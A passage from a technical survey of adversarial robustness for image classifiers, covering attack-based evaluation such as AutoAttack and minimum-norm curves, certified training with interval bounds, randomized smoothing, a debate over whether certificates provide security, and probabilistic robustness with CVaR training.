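The four defences that kept about 90% clean accuracy or more, two of which had appeared at major conferences, were hardly more robust at this radius than an undefended network. Their scores are not enough to determine whether they hid their gradients or earlier tests were too weak in some other way. Adversarially trained models lost several points of clean accuracy but kept most of their measured robustness. TRADES fell from 56.61% under twenty-step PGD to 53.08% under AutoAttack. Rice and colleagues' early-stopped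 PGD model, on a wider network, scored 53.42%, which supports their view that PGD training with early stopping had matched the newer TRADES loss.

A fixed set of attacks can't reliably measure every defence, so Croce and colleagues restrict which models may enter. A model's gradients with respect to its input must generally be non-zero, which excludes the rounding trick. Its predictions must be deterministic, because randomness makes gradient estimates noisy and can change the answer between two runs on the same image. It also must not solve an optimisation problem each time it classifies an image, since computing gradients through that process is very difficult or takes a great deal of computation.

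A defence that fails these conditions isn't necessarily weak. Croce and colleagues acknowledge that randomness can improve robustness and helps to produce certificates. They exclude randomised models because testing them properly requires an adaptive attack, one designed for the particular defence, and they know of no standard procedure that does this reliably. Excluding these models makes the ranking more trustworthy but leaves out some defences that might work.

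AutoAttack can overestimate the robustness of even eligible models, so the leaderboard accepts adaptive evaluations from outsiders and reports the lowest robust accuracy found. One warning sign is a gradient-free attack that beats the gradient-based ones, since an attacker with more information should normally do better. This happened with k-Winners-Take-All, a defence with 79.28% clean accuracy, where Square Attack lowered robust accuracy by more than ten percentage points after the gradient-based attacks had finished. AutoAttack's final figure of 18.50% already showed that the defence was weak, but Croce and colleagues lowered it to 7.40% by running Square Attack with 30 random restarts instead of one.

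### Measuring the whole curve

AutoAttack also tests only one radius at a time, and a model that is more robust than another at 8/255 may be less robust at 12/255. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) instead plots robust accuracy against radius, using minimum-norm attacks, which search for the smallest perturbation that causes a misclassification. If an attack finds distances of 2, 5, 9 and 12 levels for four images, robust accuracy is 75% at a radius of 4 levels and 50% at a radius of 8, and the attack doesn't have to be rerun for each radius.

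Different attacks do best on different images, so Scionis and colleagues keep the shortest distance that any attack in a pool finds for each image. Running the whole pool takes a lot of computation, so they built smaller ensembles by repeatedly adding whichever attack, restart or extra computation improved the estimate most per query (one forward or backward pass through the model). They chose the ensembles on 17 defences and tested them on 13 others, with limits of 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 queries per image.

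At AutoAttack's usual radii, the ensembles' advantage depended on the norm. For L2 perturbations, the largest ensemble matched or beat AutoAttack on all 13 held-out models, and its estimates of robust accuracy were 1.5 points lower on average. On one ImageNet model, it lowered the estimate from 20.3% to 15.5%. For L-infinity perturbations, it matched or beat AutoAttack on only 5 of the 13 models, and its estimates were 0.2 points higher on average. The comparison slightly disadvantages the ensembles, because Scionis and colleagues optimised them for entire curves. Still, anyone who only needs a figure for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 has little reason to switch from AutoAttack.

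A stronger argument for curves is that the ranking of defences can change with the radius. When Scionis and colleagues ran AutoAttack at a range of L2 radii on 20 CIFAR-10 defences, 17 of them moved by at least five places. On ImageNet, all ten models moved by at least two places under L-infinity attacks. They propose ranking defences by the area under the whole curve, relative to the best result that any model in the comparison achieves on each image. This avoids choosing a radius but gives weight to radii that may not matter for a particular use, so an engineer whose requirement specifies 8/255 should still read the curve at that radius.

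Curves can also save computation. More queries can only lower a model's measured curve, because further searching can only shorten the distances found. If a new model's curve after 4,000 queries already lies below an established model's curve after 12,000, Scionis and colleagues recommend rejecting the new model without running the remaining queries. The rule is sensible, but both curves are upper bounds, and a better attack could still lower the established model's curve too.

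Every attack in the ensembles' pool uses gradients, so Scionis and colleagues warn that their method does not faithfully evaluate defences with obfuscated gradients or non-differentiable parts. Earlier evaluations went wrong on the same kinds of defence. They say that gradient-free attacks could be added to the pool later. Until then, a tester who suspects gradient masking still needs a gradient-free attack such as Square Attack, and preferably an attack designed for the defence in question.

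## Certified accuracy and training for proofs

Even AutoAttack can miss a harmful perturbation, but a proof rules out any such perturbation for the inputs it covers. A verifier calculates limits on the model's outputs over the whole perturbation set, rather than searching it, and checks that the correct class still scores highest at those limits.

### From attacks to bounds

The scores that a classifier compares to pick a class are called logits. The margin over a rival class j is the logit of the correct class y minus the logit of j. A correctly classified input is robust if the smallest value of every margin over the perturbation set S is above zero:

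min_{δ ∈ S} [ f_y(x + δ) − f_j(x + δ) ] > 0 for every class j other than y

A verifier computes a lower bound on the smallest margin over all permitted perturbations, whereas an attack can only find values at or above that minimum. If the bound is 0.2, every such margin is positive and the proof is complete. If it is −0.2, the result is inconclusive, because the true minimum may still be positive.

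True robust accuracy therefore lies between certified accuracy and accuracy under attack. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) reports 64.4% certified accuracy and 70.6% accuracy under AutoAttack for one training method on CIFAR-10, at an L-infinity radius of 2/255. The gap consists of the about 6% of test images that AutoAttack did not break but the verifier did not prove safe.

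A complete verifier would settle every image if it had unlimited time. Most use branch and bound. A ReLU, the usual non-linear unit in these networks, outputs its input when that input is positive and zero otherwise. The verifier splits the problem into one case where a unit's input is positive and one where it is negative. The unit is linear within each case, so the bounds become tighter, and the verifier splits again wherever the result is still inconclusive. Thirty undecided units can produce more than a billion cases. Researchers therefore set a time limit for each image and count the image as uncertified if time runs out, so certified accuracy depends partly on the verifier and its computing budget.

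### Interval bound propagation

The cheapest way to bound a network's outputs is interval bound propagation (IBP). It calculates an interval for every unit that contains all the values the unit could take. At the input, each interval has the original value x as its centre c and ε as its radius r. A linear layer with weights W and biases b changes them to:

c′ = Wc + b, r′ = |W| r

Here |W| is the matrix of absolute weights. A ReLU acts on the two ends of the interval, which then give a new centre and radius:

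l = max(0, c′ − r′), u = max(0, c′ + r′)

c″ = (u + l)/2, r″ = (u − l)/2

The earlier worked example used the linear classifier s = 3x₁ + x₂ at the input (0.5, 0.1). For an L-infinity radius of 0.5, IBP gives a score interval with a centre of 1.6 and a radius of 0.5 × (3 + 1) = 2.0. The interval runs from −0.4 to 3.6, and −0.4 is exactly the lowest score that a permitted change can produce. IBP is exact for a single linear layer, but it becomes loose when a later layer combines units that depend on the same inputs.

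Suppose two identical hidden units both output x, which can lie anywhere between 0.4 and 0.6, and the next layer subtracts one from the other. The difference is always zero. But IBP gives each unit a centre of 0.5 and a radius of 0.1, and the weights 1 and −1 turn these into a centre of 0 and a radius of 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2. The resulting interval, from −0.2 to 0.2, allows for one unit being at 0.4 while the other is at 0.6, which can't happen. If the network's margin is this difference plus 0.1, the margin is always 0.1, but the IBP lower bound is −0.1, so the proof fails.

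*Relaxation-Informed Training of Neural Network Surrogate Models* (2026) points out that this error grows as the bounds pass through more layers. For example, a layer could replace two values a and b with a + b and a − b, with biases large enough to keep every ReLU input positive. Two such layers turn a into 2a plus a constant, so the true radius doubles, but the IBP radius quadruples. After ten such layers, the IBP interval is 32 times too wide.

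### Training on the upper bound

Adversarial training does little to make these bounds useful. One of De Palma's adversarially trained networks had 88.2% clean accuracy and 73.3% accuracy under AutoAttack at radius 2/255. A branch-and-bound verifier given up to 600 seconds per image certified only 1.2% of the first 500 test images. The network may well be robust on most of the others, but the verifier could not prove it within that limit.

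Certified training puts the bounds into the training loss. It computes the IBP lower bound on every margin and calculates the usual cross-entropy loss as if these bounds were the real margins. The result, the verified loss, can't be lower than the worst-case loss, while the loss at a point found by projected gradient descent (PGD) can't be higher:

loss at the PGD point ≤ worst-case loss ≤ verified loss

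Training can reduce the verified loss by moving the interval centres further to the correct side or by narrowing the intervals. Each layer multiplies the interval radii by the absolute values of its weights, so narrowing the intervals requires smaller weights or less reliance on terms that cancel. The trained network is easier to verify because training directly optimised the quantity the verifier computes.

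IBP training also makes the network less accurate, because the loss penalises wide intervals even when no permitted perturbation can move the output. In the twin-unit example, training would shrink the two weights even though the margin was constant. It would put the same pressure on a real network that distinguishes cats from dogs by subtle differences between units. Earlier published results for IBP training at radius 2/255 were 66.8% clean accuracy and 52.9% certified accuracy. The clean accuracy was more than 20 points below that of De Palma's adversarially trained network.

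Wide intervals also make the start of training unstable. When Gowal and colleagues introduced IBP training, they raised the radius gradually from zero and minimised a weighted sum, κ × clean loss + (1 − κ) × verified loss. They lowered κ from 1 to 0 as the radius grew, so the network learned to classify before it had to satisfy the bounds.

### Why loose bounds train better

Tighter methods such as CROWN bound each unit with linear functions of the input, so CROWN's bounds would reflect that the twin units above cancel. Networks trained on tighter bounds have generally done worse than networks trained on IBP, even though a tighter upper bound on the worst-case loss ought to be a better training target.

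Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, cite two explanations. Jovanović and colleagues attribute the result to tighter bounds making the loss discontinuous and harder to optimise. In CROWN, for example, the lower bound on the output of a ReLU whose input z can be negative or positive is either 0 or z, depending on which end of z's interval is further from zero. If a small weight update changes the interval from [−1, 0.99] to [−1, 1.01], the bound switches from 0 to z, and its lowest value drops from 0 to −1. By contrast, the ends of an IBP interval move smoothly with the weights.

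The other explanation, from Mao and colleagues, is that IBP training changes the network so that its interval bounds become fairly tight, which training on other bounds doesn't do. Loose bounds at the start then matter less than how tight the bounds are on the finished network. Neither explanation implies that loose bounds are better in principle. De Palma cites newer work which finds that networks trained with tighter bounds can represent more functions, and which tries to smooth the optimisation problem.

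### SABR and MTL-IBP

The verified loss overestimates the worst-case loss and the adversarial loss underestimates it, so the more successful methods combine them. SABR, which Müller and colleagues published in 2023, runs PGD to find a damaging point in the perturbation set. It then places a small box of radius τ × ε around that point, shifting it if necessary to keep it inside the perturbation set, and propagates only this box through the network with IBP. With τ = 1 this is ordinary IBP training, and as τ approaches zero it becomes adversarial training.

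MTL-IBP, which De Palma and others introduced in 2024, adds the two losses instead:

α × verified loss + (1 − α) × adversarial loss

A small weight α on the verified loss can have a large effect because that loss may be very large. If the verified loss is 200 and the adversarial loss is 0.5, setting α to 0.002 makes the two terms contribute 0.4 and 0.5.

Neither combined loss is an upper bound on the worst-case loss, so a low value does not prove that the network is robust. The certificates still hold because a separate verifier checks the finished network using bounds that cover the whole perturbation set.

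### Learning from a robust teacher

In knowledge distillation, a new network, the student, learns both to predict labels and to imitate a trained network, the teacher. Adversarially trained networks recognise images better than certifiably trained ones, which suggests using them as teachers. De Palma's CC-Dist uses an adversarially trained teacher with the same architecture as the student. It penalises the distance between the two networks' features, the activations just before the last layer. The rest of the loss is CC-IBP, a close relative of MTL-IBP that mixes adversarial and certified margins before computing the loss.

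| Benchmark | CC-IBP: clean / certified | CC-Dist: clean / certified |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 79.83% / 63.51% | 81.59% / 64.43% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 54.13% / 34.89% | 55.18% / 35.05% |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | 41.31% / 26.45% | 43.86% / 27.61% |
| ImageNet at 64 × 64 pixels, 1/255 | 26.41% / 13.56% | 28.62% / 14.12% |

Averaged over six training runs, clean accuracy rises by one to two and a half points, and certified accuracy rises by about a point or less. At 8/255, the difference in certified accuracy is well within the variation between runs.

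Melis and colleagues use a simpler method, AD-CERT. They train the student so that its class probabilities on an attacked image match the teacher's on the original, and they add the verified loss with a weight α. If the teacher gives two classes probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the ideal difference between the student's logits is ln(0.9/0.1), or about 2.2. With an ordinary label, the loss keeps falling as this difference grows, so no finite value is ideal. Melis and colleagues suggest that a finite target makes the objective smoother. This is plausible, but the benefit is hard to separate from the other effects of having a teacher.

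AD-CERT reached 79.2% clean and 65.1% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 2/255. Melis and colleagues reran CC-Dist with their own teacher and software and got 59.8% certified accuracy, 5.4 points less than AD-CERT in the same comparison. De Palma had obtained 64.4% with CC-Dist, so most of that gap probably comes from the teacher and the tuning. Compared with De Palma's result, AD-CERT's certified accuracy is less than one point higher, and its clean accuracy is more than two points lower.

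Both studies found that the student benefits from robust examples. De Palma got worse results with ordinarily trained teachers. Melis and colleagues also tried distillation without any certified loss. A student that copied a robust teacher only on unmodified images had 30.7% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 72.4% for the teacher and 73.6% for a student that learned from attacked images.

### Comparing whole Pareto fronts

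All of these methods have settings that trade clean accuracy for certified accuracy, and most papers report results for only one setting. Some researchers tuned for certified accuracy alone, others tuned for the sum of the two accuracies, and most did not say what they tuned for. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, instead searched for each method's Pareto front.

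They compared IBP, SABR, MTL-IBP and CROWN-IBP, which combines CROWN bounds on the final output with IBP bounds on the earlier layers. They trained the same seven-layer convolutional network with each method. The search varied the learning rate, training schedule, training radius, regularisation, attack settings and each method's own parameters, such as α or τ. The search ran three times for each method and benchmark, training 100 networks per run.

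A Bayesian optimiser fitted one statistical model to predict clean accuracy from the settings and another to predict certified accuracy, then picked the settings with the largest expected gain in hypervolume to try next. For two objectives, hypervolume is the area of all results that the current front equals or beats. A single network with 80% clean and 64% certified accuracy has a hypervolume of 0.80 × 0.64 = 0.512. Adding one with 83% and 60% increases it by 0.03 × 0.60 = 0.018, and adding one with 79% and 63% doesn't change it. Kaulen and colleagues also set minimum accuracies to avoid wasting trials on extreme networks. At radius 2/255, the minimums were 60% clean and 40% certified.

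Complete verification of every trained network would have taken far too long, so during the search they used fast incomplete methods, which can miss proofs. They ran a complete verifier only on networks from the resulting fronts, with up to 1,000 seconds per image. The fast results predicted the complete results well on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 but less well elsewhere. For MTL-IBP at 2/255, the rank correlation between the two on the front was only 0.33, so the search may have discarded some networks that would have done well under complete verification.

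The new settings improved on many results from the papers that introduced or refined each method. Each cell in the table gives clean accuracy, then certified accuracy.

| Benchmark | Method | Earlier paper | After the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | IBP | 66.84% / 52.85% | 71.40% / 55.54% |
| | CROWN-IBP | 71.52% / 53.97% | 76.78% / 59.86% |
| | SABR | 79.24% / 62.84% | 81.96% / 64.11% |
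| | MTL-IBP | 80.11% / 63.24% | 79.95% / 63.99% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | IBP | 48.94% / 34.97% | 52.59% / 35.09% |
| | CROWN-IBP | 46.29% / 33.38% | 55.11% / 33.77% |
| | SABR | 52.38% / 35.13% | 54.93% / 34.96% |
| | MTL-IBP | 53.35% / 35.44% | 55.29% / 34.49% |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | IBP | 25.92% / 17.87% | 34.24% / 20.79% |
| | CROWN-IBP | 25.62% / 17.93% | 32.38% / 20.71% |
| | SABR | 28.85% / 20.46% | 40.61% / 28.86% |
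| | MTL-IBP | 37.56% / 26.09% | 39.80% / 30.45% |

SABR gained almost 12 points of clean accuracy and 8 points of certified accuracy on Tiny ImageNet, more than most of the differences between methods that researchers had reported as progress. The older methods, IBP and CROWN-IBP, had been poorly tuned too. Later papers had dropped their gradual shift from clean to verified loss, and Kaulen and colleagues found that restoring it, with a substantial weight on the clean loss even at the end, was crucial. On MNIST at radius 0.3, by contrast, IBP, SABR and MTL-IBP all reached about 98.5% clean and 94% certified accuracy, close to what earlier papers had reported.

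No method was best in every setting. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255 and on Tiny ImageNet, SABR was best at high clean accuracy and MTL-IBP had the highest certified accuracy. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, all four methods had networks on the combined front, and the differences were modest. Plain IBP and CROWN-IBP did best at high clean accuracy, with one IBP network reaching 62.2% clean and 28.3% certified accuracy, while SABR and MTL-IBP did best at high certified accuracy, up to 35.7% for an MTL-IBP network with 51.9% clean accuracy.

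The preferred settings also changed with the radius. At 2/255, the listed MTL-IBP networks used an α of only 0.001 or 0.002, and SABR's boxes had 1% to 3% of the training radius, so training was close to adversarial training and only slightly favoured narrow intervals. At 8/255, α was between 0.2 and 0.5, and the boxes had 30% to 50% of the training radius.

A few networks from the fronts at 2/255 show how a minimum clean accuracy selects a model.

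| Method | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| SABR | 83.10% | 60.03% |
| SABR | 81.96% | 64.11% |
| SABR | 80.15% | 64.44% |
| MTL-IBP | 79.87% | 64.54% |
| MTL-IBP | 79.10% | 64.61% |

An engineer who wants the highest certified accuracy would choose the last network if there were no minimum standard accuracy. With a minimum of 80%, the best choice is the SABR network with 64.44% certified accuracy; with 81%, it is the network with 64.11%; and with 83%, only the first network qualifies. Choosing the second network over the last gains 286 correctly classified images per 10,000 but loses 50 certified ones. Choosing the first over the second gains another 114 but loses 408 certified ones. Most engineers would choose the second unless they had a firm reason to require 83%.

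Small differences in this table may be due to chance. For example, the certified accuracies of the bottom three networks are all within 0.2 points of each other. Kaulen and colleagues trained each network once during the search, so a lucky run could put a setting on the front. When they retrained the selected settings three times, standard deviations reached half a point and some settings no longer belonged on the front.

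The search also used the test set for tuning, a common practice in the field that inflates results. Kaulen and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-10 experiments with 20% of the training images set aside for tuning. At 2/255 the resulting fronts were worse for every method, and they concluded that earlier papers had substantially overestimated how well certified training generalises. Training on fewer images may explain part of the gap, but results tuned on the test set are still not reliable estimates for a deployed system.

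These fronts include networks trained without distillation that do about as well as distilled ones, or better. CC-Dist reached 81.6% clean and 64.4% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, about the same as the SABR network in the second row, which had no teacher. On Tiny ImageNet, AD-CERT certified 28.2% of images, while the retuned MTL-IBP certified 30.7% with almost the same clean accuracy. The comparison is rough because the studies tuned and verified their networks differently, but it suggests that distillation needs testing against baselines tuned equally thoroughly.

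The fronts also cover only ReLU networks trained with interval bounds. SortNet uses a different design, in which no output can change by more than the largest change to an input coordinate. If the correct class leads by more than 2ε, no permitted change can alter the prediction, so the proof needs only one pass through the network. At radius 8/255, Melis and colleagues list 54.8% clean and 40.4% certified accuracy for SortNet, and the certified figure is more than four points above the best ReLU result. At 2/255, SortNet's certified accuracy is only 56.9%, well below that of SABR and MTL-IBP.

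### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing produces a certificate without calculating bounds inside the network. It adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every coordinate of the input, records the predicted class, and repeats this many times. The smoothed classifier predicts the class that occurs most often. Although the method uses random noise, the resulting guarantee covers every perturbation within an L2 radius, including the worst one.

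If p₁ is the probability of the top class under the noise and p₂ the probability of the runner-up, Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, give the radius as:

r = (σ/2) × [Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)]

Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. With σ = 0.5, p₁ = 0.9 and p₂ = 0.1, Φ⁻¹(p₁) is 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(p₂) is −1.28, so the radius is 0.25 × 2.56 = 0.64.

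The formula assumes the worst classifier consistent with these probabilities, whose decision boundary is flat and perpendicular to the perturbation. Moving the input a distance d towards that boundary lowers the top class's probability from Φ(1.28) to Φ(1.28 − d/σ). With σ = 0.5, the probability falls to one half, a tied vote, at d = 1.28 × 0.5 = 0.64. With any other classifier consistent with these probabilities, the top class keeps at least as many votes.

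For a linear classifier, the certificate is exact. In the worked example, the score is 1.6 and the weight vector has length 3.16, so the boundary is 0.51 away. With σ = 0.5, the correct class gets 84.4% of the votes and the formula gives a radius of 0.51. A larger σ would lower the correct class's share of the votes but leave the radius the same.

In practice nobody knows p₁ exactly. If 900 of 1,000 noisy copies get the top class, the true probability is at least about 0.87 with 99.9% confidence, and using this lower limit reduces the radius from 0.64 to 0.56. Even if all 1,000 copies agreed, the radius could not exceed 1.23 at σ = 0.5, so certifying a larger radius requires more noise or many more samples.

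More noise also makes inputs harder to classify. Suppose inputs lie on a line and the correct class covers the interval from −1 to 1. An input at 0 is then a distance of 1 from the nearest boundary.

| σ | Votes for the correct class | Radius with exact probabilities | Typical radius with 1,000 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 99.99% | 0.96 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 95.4% | 0.85 | 0.74 |
| 1 | 68.3% | 0.48 | 0.35 |
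| 2 | 38.3% | none | none |

At σ = 0.25 the number of samples limits the certificate, and at σ = 1 the noise often moves the input out of its class. At σ = 2 most votes go to other classes, and if they all go to the same one, the smoothed classifier misclassifies even the centre of the correct region. Noise on photographs has the same effect when it hides the details that distinguish two classes, so increasing σ tends to lower clean accuracy. Engineers usually train the underlying network on images with noise at the chosen σ, which reduces the drop in accuracy but doesn't eliminate it.

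Smoothing works with almost any network, including ones too large for interval bounds, and the noisy copies can run in parallel on many processors. But each prediction needs many passes through the network. Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023), in *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?*, note that researchers typically evaluate such methods on only 1% of the ImageNet validation images to save time.

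An L2 certificate also covers a much smaller L-infinity radius. On a CIFAR-10 image with 3,072 coordinates, an L2 radius of 0.64 covers every L-infinity change up to 0.64/√3072 = 0.0115, or about 3/255. An L-infinity certificate of 8/255 guarantees an L2 radius of only 0.031, because a longer L2 change could be concentrated in one colour value.

### Does certification provide security?

Cullen and colleagues argue that certified robustness does not yet make deployed models secure, mainly because a certificate guarantees a constant prediction near an input whether or not that prediction is correct. Researchers can check correctness on a labelled test set, but a deployed system has no label to check against.

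An attacked input can therefore have a certificate too. In the worked example, an attacker can move the input (0.5, 0.1) to (0, −0.4), where the score is −0.4 and the prediction is wrong. That point is 0.13 from the boundary, so a verifier would issue a valid certificate for the wrong class within an L2 radius of 0.13. Cullen and colleagues conclude that a certificate doesn't show whether someone has tampered with the input. They also recommend restricting access to certificates, because an attacker who can see them learns where not to look for adversarial examples.

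This is correct, but a certificate still gives a useful guarantee when the attacker's limit is known. If a received input has a certified radius of at least ε, and the attacker can't have moved it by more than ε, the original input lies within the certified region and had the same prediction, so any attack failed to change it. In the example, the attacker moved the input by an L2 distance of 0.71, far more than the 0.13 that the certificate covers. Cullen and colleagues accept that predictions stay constant against an attacker with a known limit, but object that real attackers don't have to respect one and can rotate an image, use a different norm or make a larger change.

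Mangal and colleagues accept that norm-bounded attacks are an imperfect model of real ones. These attacks limit the attacker in ways that reality doesn't, but they also give the attacker control of every pixel. Mangal and colleagues defend robustness to them as a minimum requirement for security-critical uses, since a model that fails under tiny changes to pixel values is unlikely to withstand an attacker with more freedom. This argument supports certification as one test among several, but it doesn't show that a certified model is safe against rotations or a sticker on a traffic sign.

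A strong argument for proofs over attacks is that a defence that looks robust can fail when someone designs a better attack, as several did under AutoAttack. A sound certificate holds against any attack within its stated norm and radius, including attacks that nobody has invented yet.

Cullen and colleagues reply that words such as "guarantee" lead users to expect more than this, and that the result may be "security theater". They worry that people who deploy certified models will neglect other precautions. They don't offer a study of such users, and support the claim mainly by analogy with differential privacy, a technique for protecting personal data. They warn that formal guarantees in that field could become advertising material if developers are not open about how their systems work. The risk is credible, but clearly stating the norm, the radius and the certified share of inputs would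 address much of it.

Both papers allow for a practical use of missing certificates as warnings. Mangal and colleagues describe systems that check each input as it arrives and decline to answer when the check fails. Cullen and colleagues consider the absence of a certificate the only reliable information that current methods provide. But with 64% certified accuracy, such a system could decline to answer on up to 36% of ordinary images. A verifier that needs several minutes for a difficult image would also be too slow for many uses, and faster bounds would certify fewer images.

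The cost of the proof matters as well. De Palma's comparison of teachers and students shows what engineers give up at each radius.

| CIFAR-10 network | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Certified accuracy (first 500 images) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255, adversarial training | 88.23% | 73.26% | 1.2% |
| 2/255, CC-Dist | 81.55% | 70.71% | 64.4% |
| 8/255, adversarial training | 78.16% | 41.62% | 0.0% |
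| 8/255, CC-Dist | 55.13% | 36.80% | 35.8% |

At 8/255, the certified network is 23 points less accurate on clean images than the adversarially trained network, and it also does worse against the best standard attack. It would be the more robust of the two only if a new attack lowered the adversarially trained network's 41.6% by about five points or more. A drop of that size seems unlikely for a network with ordinary adversarial training, because the newer L-infinity attack ensembles described earlier did not improve on AutoAttack on average. Adversarial training is therefore the better choice at this radius for an engineer who needs the best expected performance, but one who must prove a minimum to a regulator or customer has to accept the loss. At 2/255, certified training provides proofs for about 64% of images and lowers clean accuracy by 6.7 points, which is much easier to justify.

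## Probabilistic robustness and training for most perturbations

Attacks and certificates both concern the worst permitted perturbation of each input. Probabilistic robustness instead measures the share of permitted perturbations on which the model fails. This makes sense when the perturbations come from something like a noisy sensor rather than an adversary.

### Average and thresholded scores

The metric needs a probability distribution over the perturbation set, most often uniform noise within an L-infinity ball. The probabilistic robustness of an input x with correct label y is then

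PR(x) = P[ f(x + δ) = y ], with δ drawn at random

The simplest summary is the average of PR(x) over the test inputs. *Probabilistically Robust Learning* (Robey, Chamon and colleagues, 2022) instead uses a thresholded form, the quantile rule described earlier. An input passes if at most a share ρ (rho) of its perturbations fail, and the score is the share of inputs that pass. Suppose three inputs have failure rates of 0%, 0.5% and 20%. Their average probabilistic robustness is 93.2%. With ρ = 1%, two of the three pass, so the thresholded score is 66.7%.

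Testers estimate these probabilities by sampling, which is much easier than searching for a worst case but is imprecise near the threshold. With 100 draws per image and ρ = 1%, an image passes if at most one draw fails. An image with a true failure rate of 2% should not pass, but it passes about 40% of the time.

Unlike randomized smoothing, which also relies on random noise, probabilistic robustness gives no worst-case guarantee.

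### The case for ignoring rare failures

Robey and colleagues argue that a few rare perturbations cause most of the loss in accuracy on unperturbed inputs that comes with worst-case training. Adversarial training treats every perturbation in the set as equally important, so it may shift the decision boundary to handle perturbations that random noise would almost never produce. Engineers in control theory and operations research have long made a similar compromise by designing systems to meet a constraint with high probability instead of always.

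They support this with a theorem about two classes whose inputs follow normal distributions around different centres. For any fixed ρ above zero and up to one half, the gap between the optimal linear classifier's error under the thresholded metric and the lowest possible clean error shrinks in proportion to 1/√d, where d is the number of input dimensions. At ρ = 0, the worst case, the gap doesn't shrink.

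This is because random perturbations in high dimensions almost always move the input much less towards the boundary than the worst perturbation does, as in the earlier example of a linear classifier. When perturbations are drawn uniformly from an L2 ball of radius ε in 3,072 dimensions, 99% of them move the input less than 0.042ε towards the boundary, while the worst moves it by the full ε. If each class centre is two standard deviations from the boundary and ε is one standard deviation, the clean error is 2.3%, the error at ρ = 1% is 2.5% and the worst-case error is 15.9%.

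This is weaker support for the method than it looks. The optimal boundaries for the three metrics differ only when one class is more common than the other. If the classes are equally common, the boundary halfway between their centres is optimal for all three metrics, so training for the worst case would not reduce clean accuracy. The theorem mainly shows that tolerating 1% of random perturbations makes the requirement far easier to meet in high dimensions.

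Robey and colleagues also claim an advantage in sample complexity, the number of training examples needed to get close to the best achievable score. They prove that for any ρ₀ between 0 and 1/2, there is a set of candidate classifiers for which worst-case learning requires a number of examples proportional to log₂(1/ρ₀), while learning with any tolerance from ρ₀ to 1 − ρ₀ requires only a constant number, as ordinary learning does. The logarithm is about 10 at ρ₀ = 1/1,000 and about 20 at ρ₀ = 1/1,000,000. Earlier work had shown that for some other sets of classifiers, no finite number of examples is enough for worst-case learning.

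The paper's introduction states without qualification that probabilistically robust learning has the same sample complexity as ordinary learning. The theorem is weaker, because it shows only that such sets of classifiers exist, and the proof constructs a different set for each ρ₀. It doesn't show how many fewer training photographs a neural network would need.

### Training on noise and on CVaR

Noise augmentation is the obvious way to train for random perturbations. It adds one randomly drawn perturbation to each training image and minimises the ordinary loss on the result, which takes hardly any longer than ordinary training. But this minimises the average loss over perturbations, which can be low even if the model fails badly on a few per cent of them.

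The thresholded metric depends on a quantile, the loss that at most a share ρ of perturbations exceed. Quantiles are hard to minimise by gradient methods, so Robey and colleagues use conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), a measure from finance that averages the worst share ρ of the losses. Suppose ten random perturbations of an image give eight losses of 0.1, one of 1 and one of 3. The mean is 0.48 and the maximum is 3. If ρ is one fifth, the CVaR is the average of 1 and 3, which is 2. The quantile is 0.1, because no more than a fifth of the losses exceed 0.1. It would still be 0.1 if the largest loss rose from 3 to 300.

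CVaR is never below the quantile, so a low CVaR guarantees a low quantile. It can also be computed without sorting the losses:

CVaR = min over α of [ α + (1/ρ) × average of max(0, ℓ − α) ]

For the ten losses and ρ = 0.2, setting α to 0.5 gives 0.5 + 5 × (0.5 + 2.5)/10 = 2, the correct value. The training algorithm draws several perturbations of each image and adjusts α in small steps, raising it if more than a fifth of the losses are above α and lowering it if fewer are. It then updates the network's parameters using only the losses above α. Finding α is a convex problem, so the search can't get stuck at a local optimum, as PGD can when searching for the worst perturbation.

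With ρ = 1, CVaR is the average loss and the method becomes noise augmentation. As ρ approaches zero, CVaR approaches the worst-case loss in theory. In practice, the algorithm averages only sampled losses, typically from 20 random perturbations per image, and the worst of these is usually far from the worst in the set.

Robey and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10 with uniform noise and an L-infinity radius of 8/255. Their thresholded score counts every test image.

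| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD attack | Thresholded score, ρ = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.38% | 1.25% | 79.17% |
| Noise augmentation | 94.21% | 1.08% | 79.19% |
| PGD training | 84.38% | 47.07% | 82.32% |
| CVaR | 93.82% | 0.71% | 88.55% |

CVaR training was about half a point less accurate on clean data than ordinary training, but it had the best thresholded score. Robey and colleagues report that it beat every baseline by more than six points, but in their figures its lead over the strongest baseline, another form of adversarial training, is 5.65 points. The lead was smaller on the other two datasets, at 1.8 points on SVHN and 0.2 on MNIST.

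An attacker doesn't draw perturbations at random. The CVaR network withstood at least 99% of random perturbations on 88.55% of images, but PGD, searching the same perturbation set, found a harmful one for all but 0.71% of images (see the PGD column). Robey and colleagues found that lowering ρ improves accuracy under attack but somewhat reduces clean accuracy. At the setting they selected for this table, the network had no useful protection against attack. A high score on this metric is therefore not evidence of security where attacks are expected.

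### PRBench and robustness "for free"

Even when random noise is the real concern, training may not need to target it directly, because a network that withstands the worst perturbation on an image also withstands all the random ones. *PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tests how far training for the worst case also protects against random noise. The benchmark covers 229 trained models, seven datasets and ten network architectures, and estimates probabilistic robustness from 100 random draws per test image.

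AT-PR is a hybrid of adversarial and probabilistic training. It runs PGD from several starting points to find a few adversarial examples for each image, then trains on the one surrounded by the largest region in which every perturbation causes a misclassification. Ordinary adversarial training targets the highest loss, which may occur in only a narrow region, but a broad region of moderate loss contains more of the random perturbations that cause misclassification.

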